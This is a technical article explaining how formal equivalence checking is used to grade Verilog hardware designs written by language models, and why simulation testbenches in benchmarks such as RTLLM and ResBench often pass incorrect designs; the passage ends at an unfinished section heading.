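# Formal equivalence checking of hardware designs written by language models

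## What language models write when they write hardware, and how it is graded

Formal equivalence checking is a method for deciding whether two digital circuit designs behave the same way. A solver, a program that searches for logical contradictions, either proves that the designs give the same outputs for every allowed input or returns an input on which their outputs differ. Engineers use the method in ordinary chip design, and researchers now also use it to grade hardware code that large language models write. They compare the model's design, called the candidate, with a trusted reference design, which many papers call the golden design.

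Language models usually write hardware in Verilog or its extension SystemVerilog. Code in these hardware description languages looks like a computer program, but it describes a circuit. *Verilog 1995, 2001, and SystemVerilog 3.1* (Edwards, 2009) traces Verilog to a logic simulator of the 1980s. Designers only later used the language as input to tools that build circuits. It still has both uses, and simulators accept some code that has no counterpart in a chip.

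Models mostly write at the register-transfer level (RTL). An RTL description consists of registers, which store values, and the logic that computes what each register will store next.

### A small module, line by line

Pinckney, Batten and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting VerilogEval*, wrote a few short circuits that a tester can show to a model as worked examples before its real task. One of them, slightly shortened here, stores a number and adds one to it:

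```verilog
module TopModule (
  input        clk,
  input        reset,
  input  [7:0] in_,
  output [7:0] out
);
  logic [7:0] reg_out;
  always @(posedge clk)
    if (reset) reg_out <= 0;
    else       reg_out <= in_;
  assign out = reg_out + 1;
endmodule
```

The line `module TopModule (` begins a module, the basic building block of a Verilog design. A module contains circuitry and connects to the rest of the design through named connections called ports, which the next four lines declare. `clk` is a single wire that carries the clock, a signal that alternates between 0 and 1 and sets the pace of the circuit. `reset` is a single wire used to put the circuit into a known state. `in_` has a bit width of eight, meaning it consists of eight wires, numbered 7 down to 0, and can carry any whole number from 0 to 255. `out` has the same width and carries the result. The `);` closes the list of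 ports.

Inside the module, `logic [7:0] reg_out;` declares an eight-bit signal that is not visible from outside. The line `always @(posedge clk)` makes this signal a register, because the statement below it takes effect only at a rising edge of the clock, when `clk` goes from 0 to 1. If `reset` is 1 at that edge, the register is set to 0. Otherwise it takes the value of `in_`. It holds its value between edges. The line `assign out = reg_out + 1;` describes an adder connected to the register's output, so `out` is always one more than the stored number. The module ends at `endmodule`.

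Four clock edges show the module at work:

| Clock edge | `reset` | `in_` | Register after the edge | `out` after the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 21 |

After a reset the output is 1, not 0, because the adder still adds 1 to the cleared register. An input of 255 gives 0 because eight bits cannot hold 256. Before the first reset, the register's value is unknown. A simulator shows this as X, a value Verilog has in addition to 0 and 1.

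The register and the adder exist side by side and work at the same time, unlike steps in a program. Verilog expresses this with the assignment `<=`, which works out all the right-hand sides before updating any registers. In an example from the primer that comes with Yosys, an open-source tool for processing Verilog, `a <= b; b <= a;` swaps two registers. With the plain `=` of most programming languages, both would end up with the old value of `b`.

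This module has a synchronous reset, which takes effect only at the clock edge. Writing `always @(posedge clk, posedge reset)` instead would make the reset asynchronous, so it would clear the register as soon as `reset` rises. A design with registers is sequential, meaning its outputs depend on earlier inputs as well as present ones. Removing the clock, the reset and the register would leave only `assign out = in_ + 1;`, a combinational design, whose outputs depend only on the present inputs.

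### From text to gates

Synthesis automatically converts such a description into an equivalent one at a lower level, called a netlist, which lists circuit elements and the connections between them. At the gate level, the elements are simple one-bit parts: AND, OR and NOT gates, for example, and flip-flops, which store one bit each. The eight-bit register above becomes eight flip-flops, and the adder becomes a small network of gates. Edwards divides synthesis into two stages. The tool first translates the text into a netlist and identifies which signals need memory. It then rearranges the netlist to make the circuit faster or smaller.

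A synthesis tool can add memory that the person or model who wrote the code didn't intend. Suppose a block is meant to be combinational but sets `f` for only three of the four combinations of two input bits. For the fourth combination, `f` has to keep its old value, so the tool adds a storage element. Giving `f` a default value prevents this.

Synthesis is followed by placement of the gates on the chip, wiring and fabrication. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) lists equivalence checking between the RTL and the netlist among the routine checks along the way.

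Only part of Verilog can be synthesized into hardware. IEEE standard 1364.1-2002 defines this subset, and the rest of the language exists for simulation. The command `#10` makes a simulator wait ten units of simulated time, but no gate corresponds to it, and synthesis tools ignore the delay. Blocks that begin with `initial` run once when a simulation starts and usually have no hardware meaning either. The same is true of commands such as `$write`, which prints a value, and `$fopen`, which opens a file. In lecture notes from Cambridge, Greaves (2018) observes that industry has settled on a very narrow subset for synthesis and that code outside it commonly comes from testbenches.

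### The standard task and its testbench

A testbench is simulation code that surrounds the design under test. It generates the clock, supplies inputs and compares the outputs with expected ones. UBC's *Simulation* (2025), a lecture handout, has a complete example for a design that keeps a running total of the odd numbers it receives. The testbench reads pairs of inputs and expected totals from a file, applies each input, waits for the clock to fall and prints an error if the design's total differs from the expected one. In the printed run, it reports one error, at the input 5. The design correctly outputs 9, the sum of 1, 3 and 5, but the file incorrectly lists 8.

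Researchers grade a language model by prompting it with a written specification and running the Verilog it returns in a testbench. According to *RTL-BenchLS* (2026), the most widely adopted benchmarks of this kind are VerilogEval and RTLLM.

*VerilogEval* (Liu, Pinckney and colleagues, 2023) uses 156 problems from HDLBits, a website that teaches Verilog through exercises. The problems range from simple combinational circuits to complex finite state machines, which move between a fixed set of states. One of the easiest is to write a module that reverses the order of eight bits. The prompt gives a one-sentence description and the module's opening lines, which list the ports and their widths, and the model writes the body. Answers may not use other modules as parts.

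Many of the exercises on the website rely on circuit diagrams, state diagrams or waveforms, which Liu and colleagues rewrote as text by hand. They took particular care to specify which clock edge the circuit responds to, whether a reset is active at 1 or at 0, and whether it is synchronous, because descriptions can be ambiguous on these points. They also had GPT-3.5 write a second set of 143 descriptions from the reference code.

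VerilogEval's testbenches run the candidate and a reference solution in the open-source simulator Icarus Verilog and compare their outputs. They compare sequential designs at clock edges and combinational designs whenever an input changes. Some of the inputs are hand-picked patterns. The rest are random and run from a few hundred clock cycles for simple problems to several thousand for harder ones.

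Pinckney and colleagues revised the benchmark in 2024, keeping the 156 problems and adding a question-and-answer format in which the model receives a list of ports and writes the whole module. The revised benchmark also sorts failures by cause. Some candidates do not compile, perhaps because the model left out the module declaration or used a clock that is not among the ports. Others compile but fail in simulation, for example because they reset asynchronously when the task calls for a synchronous reset.

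RTLLM has fewer and longer designs. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *RTLLM*, began with 30, and Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *OpenLLM-RTL*, expanded the set to 50. It covers arithmetic (adders, multipliers, dividers), memories, control circuits such as counters, and a mixed group that includes a traffic light controller and a calendar. Each design comes as three files:

- a description in plain language, which should be good enough for a human designer to write a correct design from it, and which fixes the module's name and the name and width of every port
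- a testbench with input values and the correct output values
- a reference design that an engineer wrote by hand

RTLLM's goals are for the candidate to synthesize without syntax errors, pass every test case, and compare well with the engineer's reference design in speed, power and area. Unlike VerilogEval, RTLLM uses the reference to judge the candidate's quality, since its testbench already contains the right answers.

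The designs in both benchmarks are small by industrial standards. *RealBench* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 16 lines of code per design in the revised VerilogEval and 46 in the larger RTLLM. Its own 60 modules, which come from published designs such as a processor core and an SD card controller, average 241 lines.

### Counting successes with pass@k

A language model can give a different answer each time it receives the same prompt, so one attempt is a noisy measure of what it can do. Most papers report pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k answers to a problem is correct. In practice, an answer counts as correct if it passes the grader.

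The simplest way to measure this would be to draw k answers per problem and count the problems with at least one success, but the result varies a good deal from run to run. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, proposed an estimate that makes better use of the samples, and VerilogEval adopted it. The tester draws n answers per problem, with n at least as large as k, and counts the number c that pass. The remaining f = n − c answers fail. The estimate for one problem is

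$$1 - \frac{\binom{f}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to pick k of the n answers, and the numerator is the number of ways to pick k answers that all failed. The fraction is therefore the chance that k answers picked at random all failed, and one minus the fraction is the chance that at least one succeeded. The benchmark's pass@k is the average of this estimate over all problems.

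If 5 of 20 answers to a problem pass, the formula gives 5/20, or 25%, for k = 1. For k = 5, 3,003 of the 15,504 possible sets of five answers contain only failures, so the estimate is about 81%. For k = 10 it is about 98%. Chen and colleagues show that the estimate is biased if one instead treats the 25% as the true success rate and computes 1 − 0.75⁵, which gives 76% for k = 5.

The choice of k changes what a score means. With k = 10, a model gets credit for a problem even if nine of the ten answers are wrong, which is equivalent to testing all ten and keeping one that passes. Pinckney and colleagues report only pass@1, reasoning that a designer who uses an assistant typically asks once. The formula does not depend on the grader. If a solver replaces the testbench, c becomes the number of answers that the solver proved equivalent to the reference.

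### Proof in place of test cases

A testbench tries only some of the possible inputs, so a design can pass every test and still be wrong. *VeriInteresting* (Collini, Hennessee and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with equivalence checking, which covers all input states but needs more computation and a reference ("golden") design to compare against.

The combinational version of the module above, with the single line `assign out = in_ + 1;`, can serve as a reference. Suppose one candidate has `assign out = -(~in_);`, which flips every bit and then negates the result. In eight-bit arithmetic this always gives the same number as the reference, and a solver can prove it. Another candidate adds one but stops at 255 instead of returning to 0. It agrees with the reference on every one of the 256 possible inputs except 255, where the reference gives 0 and the candidate gives 255. The solver returns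 that input as a counterexample. For a sequential design, a counterexample is a series of inputs over several clock cycles, since the difference may appear only after the registers have reached certain values. On a hard problem, the solver may also run out of time and return no verdict.

Formal equivalence checking requires a trustworthy reference design, because it proves that a candidate matches the reference, not that it meets the written specification. If the reference has a bug, a candidate with the same bug passes. VerilogEval and RTLLM both include reference designs, but they use simulation to test candidates.

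The two designs also need the same interface, because the tool has to feed the same inputs to both and compare matching outputs. It cannot do this if a port in the candidate has a different name or width. Even with matching ports, the designs behave differently if the reference resets when `reset` is 1 and the candidate resets when it is 0. This is why Jin and colleagues' specifications include a table of ports with their directions and widths, and describe the clock and reset separately.

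Finally, both designs must use only the synthesizable part of the language. RealBench's formal check uses Yosys to turn the candidate and the reference into netlists, then compares them with JasperGold, a commercial verification tool. Where a module contains smaller modules, Jin and colleagues supply trusted versions of them, so a model asked to write only the outer module does not fail because of a fault in a smaller one.

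## Why digital hardware suits grading against a reference design

Researchers can also grade ordinary software by proof, but the proof succeeds less often than it does for hardware. *Faultless* (Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz, 2026) describes a checker for neural decompilers, models that translate machine code back into a language such as C. The checker can try to prove that a C function written by a model does the same thing as the original function. Comparing a candidate circuit with a reference design is the hardware version of this task, and circuits avoid most of what makes it difficult in software.

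### Properties that make circuits easier to compare

A synthesized circuit with n one-bit flip-flops has a fixed n and therefore at most 2ⁿ states. The eight-bit register in the example module has 256. *Retiming and Resynthesis* (Jiang and Brayton, 2006) models such a circuit as a finite state machine, which consists of a set of states, the states the circuit can start in, the possible inputs and outputs, and two functions that give the next state and the output.

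A C program has no such fixed inventory. It can allocate more heap memory while it runs, and a function can call itself any number of times. Dramko and colleagues attribute the difficulty of comparing programs to loops and recursion. Verilog has loops too, but a synthesis tool turns a loop into a fixed number of copies of the same hardware, so the number of repetitions must be fixed before synthesis.

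Every signal in a circuit also has a fixed bit width, so a checker can treat each wire as a variable that is either 0 or 1. Overflow is part of the circuit's behavior. By contrast, decompilers often recover the wrong integer types, so Dramko and colleagues usually model C integers as having unlimited size. They switch to fixed-width integers only if one of the functions manipulates individual bits.

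A circuit affects its surroundings only through its output ports, whereas a C function can also change memory that other parts of the program use later. Faultless therefore compares the returned values and the heap memory reachable from the return value and from each argument. It also checks that every function call in one version has a counterpart in the other, with the same arguments and under the same conditions.

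The declared ports of two hardware designs show which inputs and outputs correspond. *EquivFusion* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source equivalence checker that connects the ports by name and stops with an error if their number, names or types do not match. Decompiled code has lost its original names, and the model may invent new ones for functions and global variables, so Faultless has to search for a consistent one-to-one mapping between the two sets of names.

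The clock divides a circuit's behavior into steps. *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling* (Seufert and Scholl, 2026) defines two circuits as equivalent if, starting from their initial states, they give the same outputs at every step for every possible sequence of shared inputs. Two C functions have no such common steps. Faultless matches each loop in one function with a loop in the other and compares them repetition by repetition, which can fail if a compiler has restructured the loop. However, the definition for circuits is strict, and a candidate that gives the right numbers one clock cycle late does not meet it.

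Finally, synthesis reduces RTL to gates, and gates translate directly into logic. In their lecture slides, Feng and Abraham (2021), in *Formal Equivalence Checking*, show how to write a gate as a formula for a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a Boolean formula true. An AND gate with inputs a and b and output y becomes three conditions that must all hold:

$$(\lnot y \lor a) \land (\lnot y \lor b) \land (y \lor \lnot a \lor \lnot b)$$

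An AND gate with inputs a and b and output y can be written as three conditions: y is 0 or a is 1, y is 0 or b is 1, and y is 1 or at least one input is 0. The first two force both inputs to be 1 when y is 1, and the last forces y to be 1 when both inputs are 1. A whole netlist becomes a list of such conditions, which grows in proportion to the number of gates. A C function, by contrast, may not even compile outside its program, because it refers to functions and variables defined elsewhere.

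Dramko and colleagues tested their checker on pairs of functions that should be equivalent, each made up of an original C function and the output of a conventional decompiler. They removed pairs with features the checker does not support, such as unions and inline assembly, which left 1,565 of 2,229 pairs for code compiled without optimization. The checker proved 51% of these equivalent, and 43% to 45% of the pairs from optimized code. It crashed on 17% to 22%.

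Some of the failures have nothing to do with the nature of software. Dramko and colleagues examined 30 pairs that the checker had rejected and attributed 17 to ordinary bugs, unsupported features and faults in the dataset. In another four, the decompiler had changed the function's behavior. The remaining nine came from basic limits of the method. The task is also harder than comparing two complete programs, since the checker has no access to the code around each function. The success rate is therefore not an upper limit for software in general.

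### What complexity theory promises

Complexity theory classifies problems by the time or memory that the hardest cases require. The three kinds of comparison fall into very different classes:

| Comparison | Complexity | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Two combinational circuits | coNP-complete | A counterexample is quick to confirm, but no known method is fast on every pair |
| Two sequential circuits | PSPACE-complete | A moderate amount of memory is enough, but the time can grow exponentially |
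| Two programs in general | Undecidable | No method gives the right answer for every pair |

Jiang and Brayton give the result for combinational circuits, and Seufert and Scholl state the results for both combinational and sequential circuits. Dramko and colleagues give the result for programs, as does *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for judging whether two programs are equivalent.

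Two combinational circuits are not equivalent if their outputs differ on even one input, and anyone can confirm the difference by working out both outputs for that input. Proving that no such input exists is harder. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, or about 18 quintillion, so a checker cannot try them one by one and has to prove that the outputs match for many inputs at once.

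For sequential circuits, equivalence also depends on which states the circuits can reach. Suppose two designs each contain a 64-bit counter that starts at zero and goes up by one every clock cycle. If their outputs differ only when the counter reaches its highest value, the shortest counterexample is about 18 quintillion cycles long. A chip running at a billion cycles per second would need about 585 years to get there. Listing all the states does not help much either, because 30 flip-flops already allow more than a billion.

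A sound equivalence checker never approves two programs that differ, and a complete one proves every equivalent pair. Because program equivalence is undecidable, no checker for general programs can be both, as Dramko and colleagues point out. They chose soundness. Alive2, which checks compiler optimizations, gives up some soundness instead. It follows loops for a limited number of iterations, so it can approve an optimization that goes wrong only in later iterations.

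Sound and complete methods exist for checking the equivalence of finite circuits. Given enough time and memory, such a method always ends with a proof or a counterexample, but it may not finish within a grader's time limit.

The theoretical gap between hardware and software is also somewhat narrower than it appears in the table. Undecidability applies to programs with unlimited memory, but a real computer's memory is finite, so every program running on one is a finite-state system too. This rarely makes it practical to compare two programs, because a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states. Much of the advantage of hardware modules comes from their small, explicit state and simple interface.

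These results describe the worst cases, so they don't reliably predict how long a particular check will take. Engineers routinely compare circuits with far too many possible inputs to enumerate, yet the same tools fail on some much smaller arithmetic circuits. The difficulty of a check often depends more on the internal structure of the two circuits than on their size.

### How chip companies came to rely on equivalence checking

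A chip design goes through many changes between RTL and manufacture. *Shift-Left Techniques in Electronic Design Automation* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists layout planning, construction of the clock network, final analysis and late fixes in addition to synthesis, placement and wiring. The last stage is tapeout, when the company prepares the final data for fabrication. Software automates many of these steps, and any of them could introduce a fault. A fault that survives until tapeout may force the company to manufacture a corrected version of the chip.

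*RTL2RTL Formal Equivalence* (KiranKumar, Gupta and Bindumadhava, 2014), an account of work at Intel, reports that formal equivalence checking is most commonly used to compare RTL with its netlist. If the two designs have the same registers, the tool can pair the registers and compare only the combinational logic between them. This turns a sequential problem into a much easier combinational one.

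Some changes, such as retiming, do not preserve the registers. Retiming moves registers across logic to allow a faster clock or save area. For example, a circuit might store two bits in registers a and b and feed them to an AND gate. A retimed version can compute the AND first and store the result in a single register c. The outputs stay the same if c starts at the AND of the starting values of a and b, but no register in the original circuit corresponds to c.

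In 1998, when such optimizations were becoming more common, the general methods for checking them explored the states of both circuits together and did not scale well. Van Eijk's *Sequential Equivalence Checking without State Space Traversal* proposed looking for matching signals inside the two circuits instead. In 2006, Jiang and Brayton wrote that the industry still did not widely combine retiming with resynthesis, which rewrites the logic between registers, partly because the results were hard to verify.

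Clock gating is another common reason for a sequential check. It saves power by stopping the clock to registers that are not in use. KiranKumar and colleagues compared a design with clock gating enabled against the same design with it disabled. Their usual simulation tests could miss rare cases where a clock stopped at the wrong moment. The handbook *Formal Verification Testbenches* (Seligman, Kumar and Jain, due March 2027) has a chapter on this kind of check.

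The Intel team also used equivalence checking when adding instructions to a graphics processor. They restricted the inputs so that the new instruction could not occur, then compared the new design with the old one to confirm that everything else still worked. In another case, separately proving every arithmetic operation correct took three to five days on ten machines. Comparing the design with an earlier version took less than an hour on one machine, and this was enough only because the earlier version had already passed those proofs.

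Zhu and colleagues and Feng and Abraham describe what the main commercial tools compare:

| Tool | Company | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Formality | Synopsys | RTL with a netlist, and also two RTL designs or two netlists |
| Conformal | Cadence | RTL with a netlist |
| SEC, SEQ and SLEC | Several vendors | Two sequential designs, whose registers need not match |
| VC Formal DPV | Synopsys | A C or C++ model with RTL |
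| C2RTL | Cadence | A C or C++ model with RTL |

The entry for Formality also draws on *Equivalence Checking of Retimed Circuits* (Netolická, 2005), a master's thesis written with the Formality team at Synopsys. Open-source alternatives include ABC and EQY, which is part of the Yosys project. They mainly compare RTL and gate-level designs.

Equivalence checking tools can still give wrong verdicts, despite their long use in industry. Feng and Abraham warn of false positives, in which a tool declares two different designs equivalent, and note that this has happened on real projects. This may occur even when the tool is working correctly. For instance, if an engineer enters contradictory assumptions about the inputs, no legal input remains, so every comparison passes.

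### A transformed copy and an independent design

The industrial record is limited evidence that equivalence checking will work for grading language models, because in most industrial checks one design is a transformed copy of the other. Netolická notes that the second design usually results from synthesizing or optimizing the reference. The two therefore tend to share registers, names and much of their internal logic. A language model that works from a written specification, without the reference, may choose different registers or a different algorithm.

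Equivalence checkers depend heavily on structure shared by the two circuits. *Structure-Aware Computing, Partial Quantifier Elimination And SAT* (2024) describes how the most efficient checkers work through similar combinational circuits in stages, proving simple relations between internal signals until they reach the outputs. Each proof is small because it builds on the previous ones. *Partial Quantifier Elimination By Certificate Clauses* (2020) cites an earlier result that a central step in one method of this kind becomes exponentially easier if the circuits are structurally similar.

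Van Eijk found that, on average, 85% of the signals in a set of standard test circuits had an equivalent signal in versions that other researchers had retimed and optimized. After a further round of optimization, the average fell to 54%. His method still verified most of the circuits, so the two designs don't have to be nearly identical. But the optimized circuits were all derived from the originals, and an independently written design may have less in common with its reference.

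Jiang and Brayton studied how hard it is to check that a circuit is still equivalent to the original after repeated retiming and resynthesis. If the checker has a complete record of the changes, it can verify them one at a time, and the problem is coNP-complete. Without the record, the problem is PSPACE-complete, as hard as comparing two arbitrary sequential circuits. Jiang and Brayton recommend keeping the record or running a check after every step. A grader can do neither with an independent candidate, because no series of steps connects it to the reference.

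Even when one design is a transformed copy of the other, the harder cases remain a research problem. Seufert and Scholl report that existing tools still have difficulty with retiming followed by further changes to the sequential logic.

Language models can also produce transformed copies when asked to improve an existing design. In *GateTruth*, Bhadra (2026) gave seven models three such tasks. Two were to make a multiplier and a multiply-accumulate unit meet a faster clock, and the third was to reduce a filter's power consumption. Each new design had to pass simulation and then an equivalence check against the original, with a limit of 60 seconds. Most of the designs that passed simulation also passed the equivalence check, but none met its speed or power target.

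One model's multiply-accumulate unit was provably equivalent to the original but still 0.585 nanoseconds too slow. Bhadra suggests that a design may have to stay close to the original to pass the equivalence check, which may rule out the larger changes needed for speed. For example, adding a pipeline stage would make the circuit faster, but its outputs would arrive a cycle later and the check would fail. Bhadra has not produced a solution that passes both the equivalence and timing tests, so the targets may be impossible to meet under these rules.

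There is also evidence that a checker can handle designs written in quite different ways. Zhu and colleagues compared a bubble sort in C++ with a bitonic sort in the hardware language Chisel. Bubble sort repeatedly compares neighboring numbers in sequence, while bitonic sort arranges its comparisons so that many can happen in parallel. The solver proved that the two always give the same result, and when the researchers reversed the sorting order in one, it found the difference. This is a single, fairly small example, and both algorithms consist of comparisons and swaps, but it shows that a proof can succeed even when the two designs don't derive from a common source.

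Benchmark candidates tend to be easier to check against a reference than arbitrary independent designs, because they are usually short, the prompt fixes their ports, and the specification often suggests what the registers should hold. A model and an engineer who both write an eight-bit counter will probably each use one eight-bit register. Zheng and colleagues describe FormalEval, a grader that runs sequential equivalence checks between generated RTL and a reference. *NotSoTiny* (2025) does the same for larger modules, but its proofs cover only input sequences up to a limited length.

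A valid proof or counterexample is just as strong for an independently written design as for a transformed copy of the reference, but the checker is more likely to time out on the independent design. If a grader counts timeouts as failures, it may reject a correct but unusual candidate and accept one that happens to resemble the reference.

### Circuits that remain difficult

Large multipliers are known to be hard to check, and engineers often use specialized tools for them. Large memories are also hard to check because every stored bit adds to the state. The method does not apply to analog circuits because their signals vary continuously instead of being 0 or 1.

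Engineers commonly treat such parts as black boxes. As Feng and Abraham explain, the tool then checks the logic that feeds the box and the logic that receives its outputs, but ignores what is inside. This works well if both designs contain the same purchased memory block, but it doesn't help grade a memory or multiplier that the language model wrote.

Design size is a limit even for ordinary logic, because the tool has to handle two designs at once. KiranKumar and colleagues dealt with this by proving the largest blocks separately, then treating them as black boxes when checking the whole design. *FormalRTL* (2026) presents a system that generates RTL and checks it against software models. The system also breaks large designs into smaller parts, but the paper still reports a gap between what it can handle and full industrial designs.

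A common step is harder to define in designs with several clocks. Jiang and Brayton assume that all registers respond to the same clock. If two clocks run independently, the order of their edges can change over time, and the checker needs extra assumptions about which orders are possible. A signal that crosses between the clocks can also change just as a register samples it, leaving the register briefly at a voltage that is neither 0 nor 1. A model with only zeros and ones cannot represent this directly, so two designs can be equivalent in the model and still differ in how reliably they work on a chip.

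## What simulation testbenches miss

A few teams have measured how often testbenches pass wrong designs by applying a stricter check, formal equivalence checking, to the designs that passed.

### Passing designs that fail a formal check

Jin and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write the 50 designs in the second version of RTLLM and tested its answers with the benchmark's own testbenches. They then compared the passing answers with the reference designs, using the same formal check as in RealBench, and 44.2% failed. GPT-4-Turbo's pass@1 was 51.3%, so if every failure was a real fault, about 29% of its answers were correct.

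The team made the same comparison on RealBench's own 60 modules, for which they had written more thorough testbenches. They studied each reference design by hand and added test situations until the inputs ran every line of its code. Most models answered each task 20 times. The table gives pass@1 under both graders for six of the models:

| Model | Testbench | Formal check | Share of passing answers that failed the formal check |
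|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 9.4% | 4.4% | 53% |
| RTLCoder | 3.4% | 2.0% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 10.9% | 8.8% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.8% | 10.8% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.0% | 7.8% | 3% |
| o1-preview | 13.3% | 13.3% | 0% |

The share in the last column ranges from 0% to 100% across the models, but both extremes come from very few answers. The 100% is for CodeV, a small model specialized in Verilog, and only three or four of its 1,200 answers passed the testbenches. o1-preview answered each task only once, so its 13.3% represents eight designs. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may make different mistakes.

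The tests used in *NotSoTiny* were much weaker. Its tasks come from Tiny Tapeout, an educational program that manufactures small chip designs from many contributors, and each task is to write one missing module of a project. The researchers inserted three models' answers into the projects and ran the projects' own tests. Between 95% and 97% of the answers that were valid Verilog passed, but only about a fifth of the best models' answers passed an equivalence check.

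To see why the tests were so lenient, the researchers ran them in Synopsys VCS, a commercial simulator that records how much of a design the inputs exercise. Its score combines line coverage, the share of code lines that run, with similar measures for conditions, branches, state machines and signals that switch between 0 and 1. The median project scored about 67%. The tests are Python programs, which normally use the command `assert` to check a result, so the researchers also counted how often that word appears in each project's test files and found a median of one. Only about 26% of the testbenches had both more than one assertion and at least 80% coverage.

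The number of assertions is a crude measure of how much a testbench checks, since a single assertion inside a loop can check thousands of outputs. But an incorrect module will pass if the testbench doesn't check the outputs it affects. The tests also run whole projects, so they can detect a fault in one module only if it reaches the project's outputs.

### Planting faults on purpose

Mutation testing measures a testbench more directly. A program makes many copies of the reference design, called mutants, each with one small fault, such as a reversed comparison or an inverted output. The testbench runs on every mutant, and its score is the share it rejects.

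Bhadra applied this method to the RTLLM testbenches that Jin and colleagues had used. Four of the 50 designs were excluded because their references failed their own testbenches in the open-source simulator. For the other 46, the testbenches rejected 440 of 775 mutants, or 56.8%. The median score per design was higher, 74.0%, because the testbenches did worst on the designs with the most places to put a fault. Among the third of designs with the most mutants, the median was 61.4%, compared with 100% among the third with the fewest.

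Thirteen testbenches rejected every mutant and three rejected none. One of those three, for an 8-bit adder, passed a version whose sum was inverted. This is a very basic fault, but it was the adder's only mutant, so the testbench's score of 0% rests on a single case.

*VeriBugBench* (2026) reports lower scores. For 23 RTLLM designs, the original testbenches detected an average of 42% of the mutants. The average for the whole collection was 36%, and improved testbenches raised it only to 39.5%. The original testbench for one memory writes to address zero and reads the value back 100 times, but never uses another address.

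Some mutants behave exactly like the original design, and no testbench can reject those. Bhadra did not filter them out, so the scores may somewhat understate the quality of the testbenches. Zheng and colleagues describe the same weakness in testbenches written by language models, which may accept the reference design but fail to reject faulty versions of it.

### Three test vectors for 16.7 million inputs

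Guo and Zhao (2025), in *ResBench*, published 56 design problems, each with a fixed set of test cases. One problem, `air_quality_index`, has three 8-bit inputs for pollution readings: `pm2_5` and `pm10` for fine and coarser particles, and `no2` for nitrogen dioxide. Their 24 bits allow 16,777,216 combinations. Khosh Solat, Hassan and colleagues (2026) point out in a research proposal, *Ask the model k times*, that the official testbench tries three of them. They used a solver to show that two answers that had both passed were not equivalent.

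The module needs the smallest of the three readings. One answer finds it correctly with a single `assign` statement. The other uses a series of `if` statements, and when `pm2_5` is less than `pm10` it runs this code:

```verilog
if (pm10 >= no2) begin
  max_val = pm10;
  min_val = pm2_5;
end
```

The code finds the largest reading correctly, but it never compares `no2` with `pm2_5`, so it can get the smallest wrong. In the solver's counterexample, `pm2_5` is 254, `pm10` is 255 and `no2` is 251. The code picks 254 as the smallest reading instead of 251, and the module outputs 355 instead of 354.

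The minimum is wrong whenever `no2` < `pm2_5` < `pm10`. Any three different numbers from 0 to 255 fit this order in exactly one way, so the number of affected inputs is

$$\binom{256}{3} = 2{,}763{,}520$$

or 16.5% of all combinations. If a fault affects a fraction p of the inputs, the chance that N independent, uniformly random vectors all miss it is

$$(1-p)^N$$

The chance that three random vectors all miss the fault is 0.835³, or about 58%. The chance of missing it at the module's output is probably higher. In the counterexample, an error of 3 in the minimum changes the output by only 1, so a smaller error may not change it at all. The official test vectors are fixed, so this testbench misses the fault every time.

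A hundred random vectors would almost certainly have exposed the fault. Even if only half of the affected inputs changed the output, all 100 would miss it about twice in 10,000 runs.

Random vectors are much less likely to expose a fault that affects very few inputs. Suppose a circuit should raise an alarm when a 32-bit number is greater than a fixed limit, but the code says `>=` instead of `>`. The circuit is then wrong for one value out of about 4.3 billion. A thousand random vectors have about a 2.3 in 10 million chance of including that value, and an even chance would take about three billion vectors.

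An engineer who thinks to test the limit value needs only one vector. *ChipBench* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests each design with both hand-made corner cases and more than 1,000 random inputs. A solver can find that value from the logic of the two circuits, so nobody has to suspect it in advance.

Khosh Solat and colleagues examined seven ResBench modules in this way. For four of them, they found passing answers that provably behaved differently from each other. If a module's specification allows only one behavior, at least one of the differing answers must be wrong.

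### Why line coverage does not close the gap

On average, RTLLM's testbenches run 96% of the lines in the reference designs, according to Jin and colleagues, and RealBench's run all of them. Both sets of testbenches still passed some designs that failed the formal check.

Line coverage records that a line ran, but not whether it ran with values that would expose an error. The correct minimum in the air quality module is a single statement, so one test vector is enough to cover it. The faulty line `min_val = pm2_5;` also gives the correct result, 10, when `pm2_5` is 10, `no2` is 20 and `pm10` is 30. A testbench could therefore run every line of both designs and still pass the faulty one.

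RealBench's 100% line coverage is measured on the reference design, but its testbenches are used to check the model's code. That code may contain a branch for a special case that the reference handles without one, and inputs chosen to cover the reference may never reach that branch. Even full line coverage of the model's code could miss a case the model omitted, because there is no line for it.

Sequential designs add another difficulty because the order of the inputs matters. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoVeriFix*, have a language model write a Python version of a circuit, along with test inputs. They measure the line coverage of the Python code and ask the model for more inputs until coverage reaches at least 85%. Their example is a state machine with four states, A to D, a one-bit input and an output that is 1 only in state D:

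| State | Next state if the input is 0 | Next state if the input is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | B |
| B | C | B |
| C | A | D |
| D | C | B |

The state machine starts in state A. The model's first test, 1, 1, 0, ends in state C, so the output is never 1. After feedback on coverage, the model proposed 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, which visits all four states but skips two of the eight transitions, from A on input 0 and from D on input 1. This sequence leaves only a few lines of the Python code unexecuted, so it should satisfy the 85% requirement. However, a Verilog design that goes from D to the wrong state on input 1 would still pass the test.

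Better coverage helps. With GPT-4 on the second version of RTLLM, coverage feedback reduced the share of wrong designs among those that passed the generated tests from 28.4% to 7.6%. The final tests covered about 91% of the lines. However, Tan and colleagues appear to have used the benchmark's usual testbenches to decide which designs were correct. If so, neither percentage includes wrong designs that passed both sets of tests.

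### Whether every formal failure is a bug

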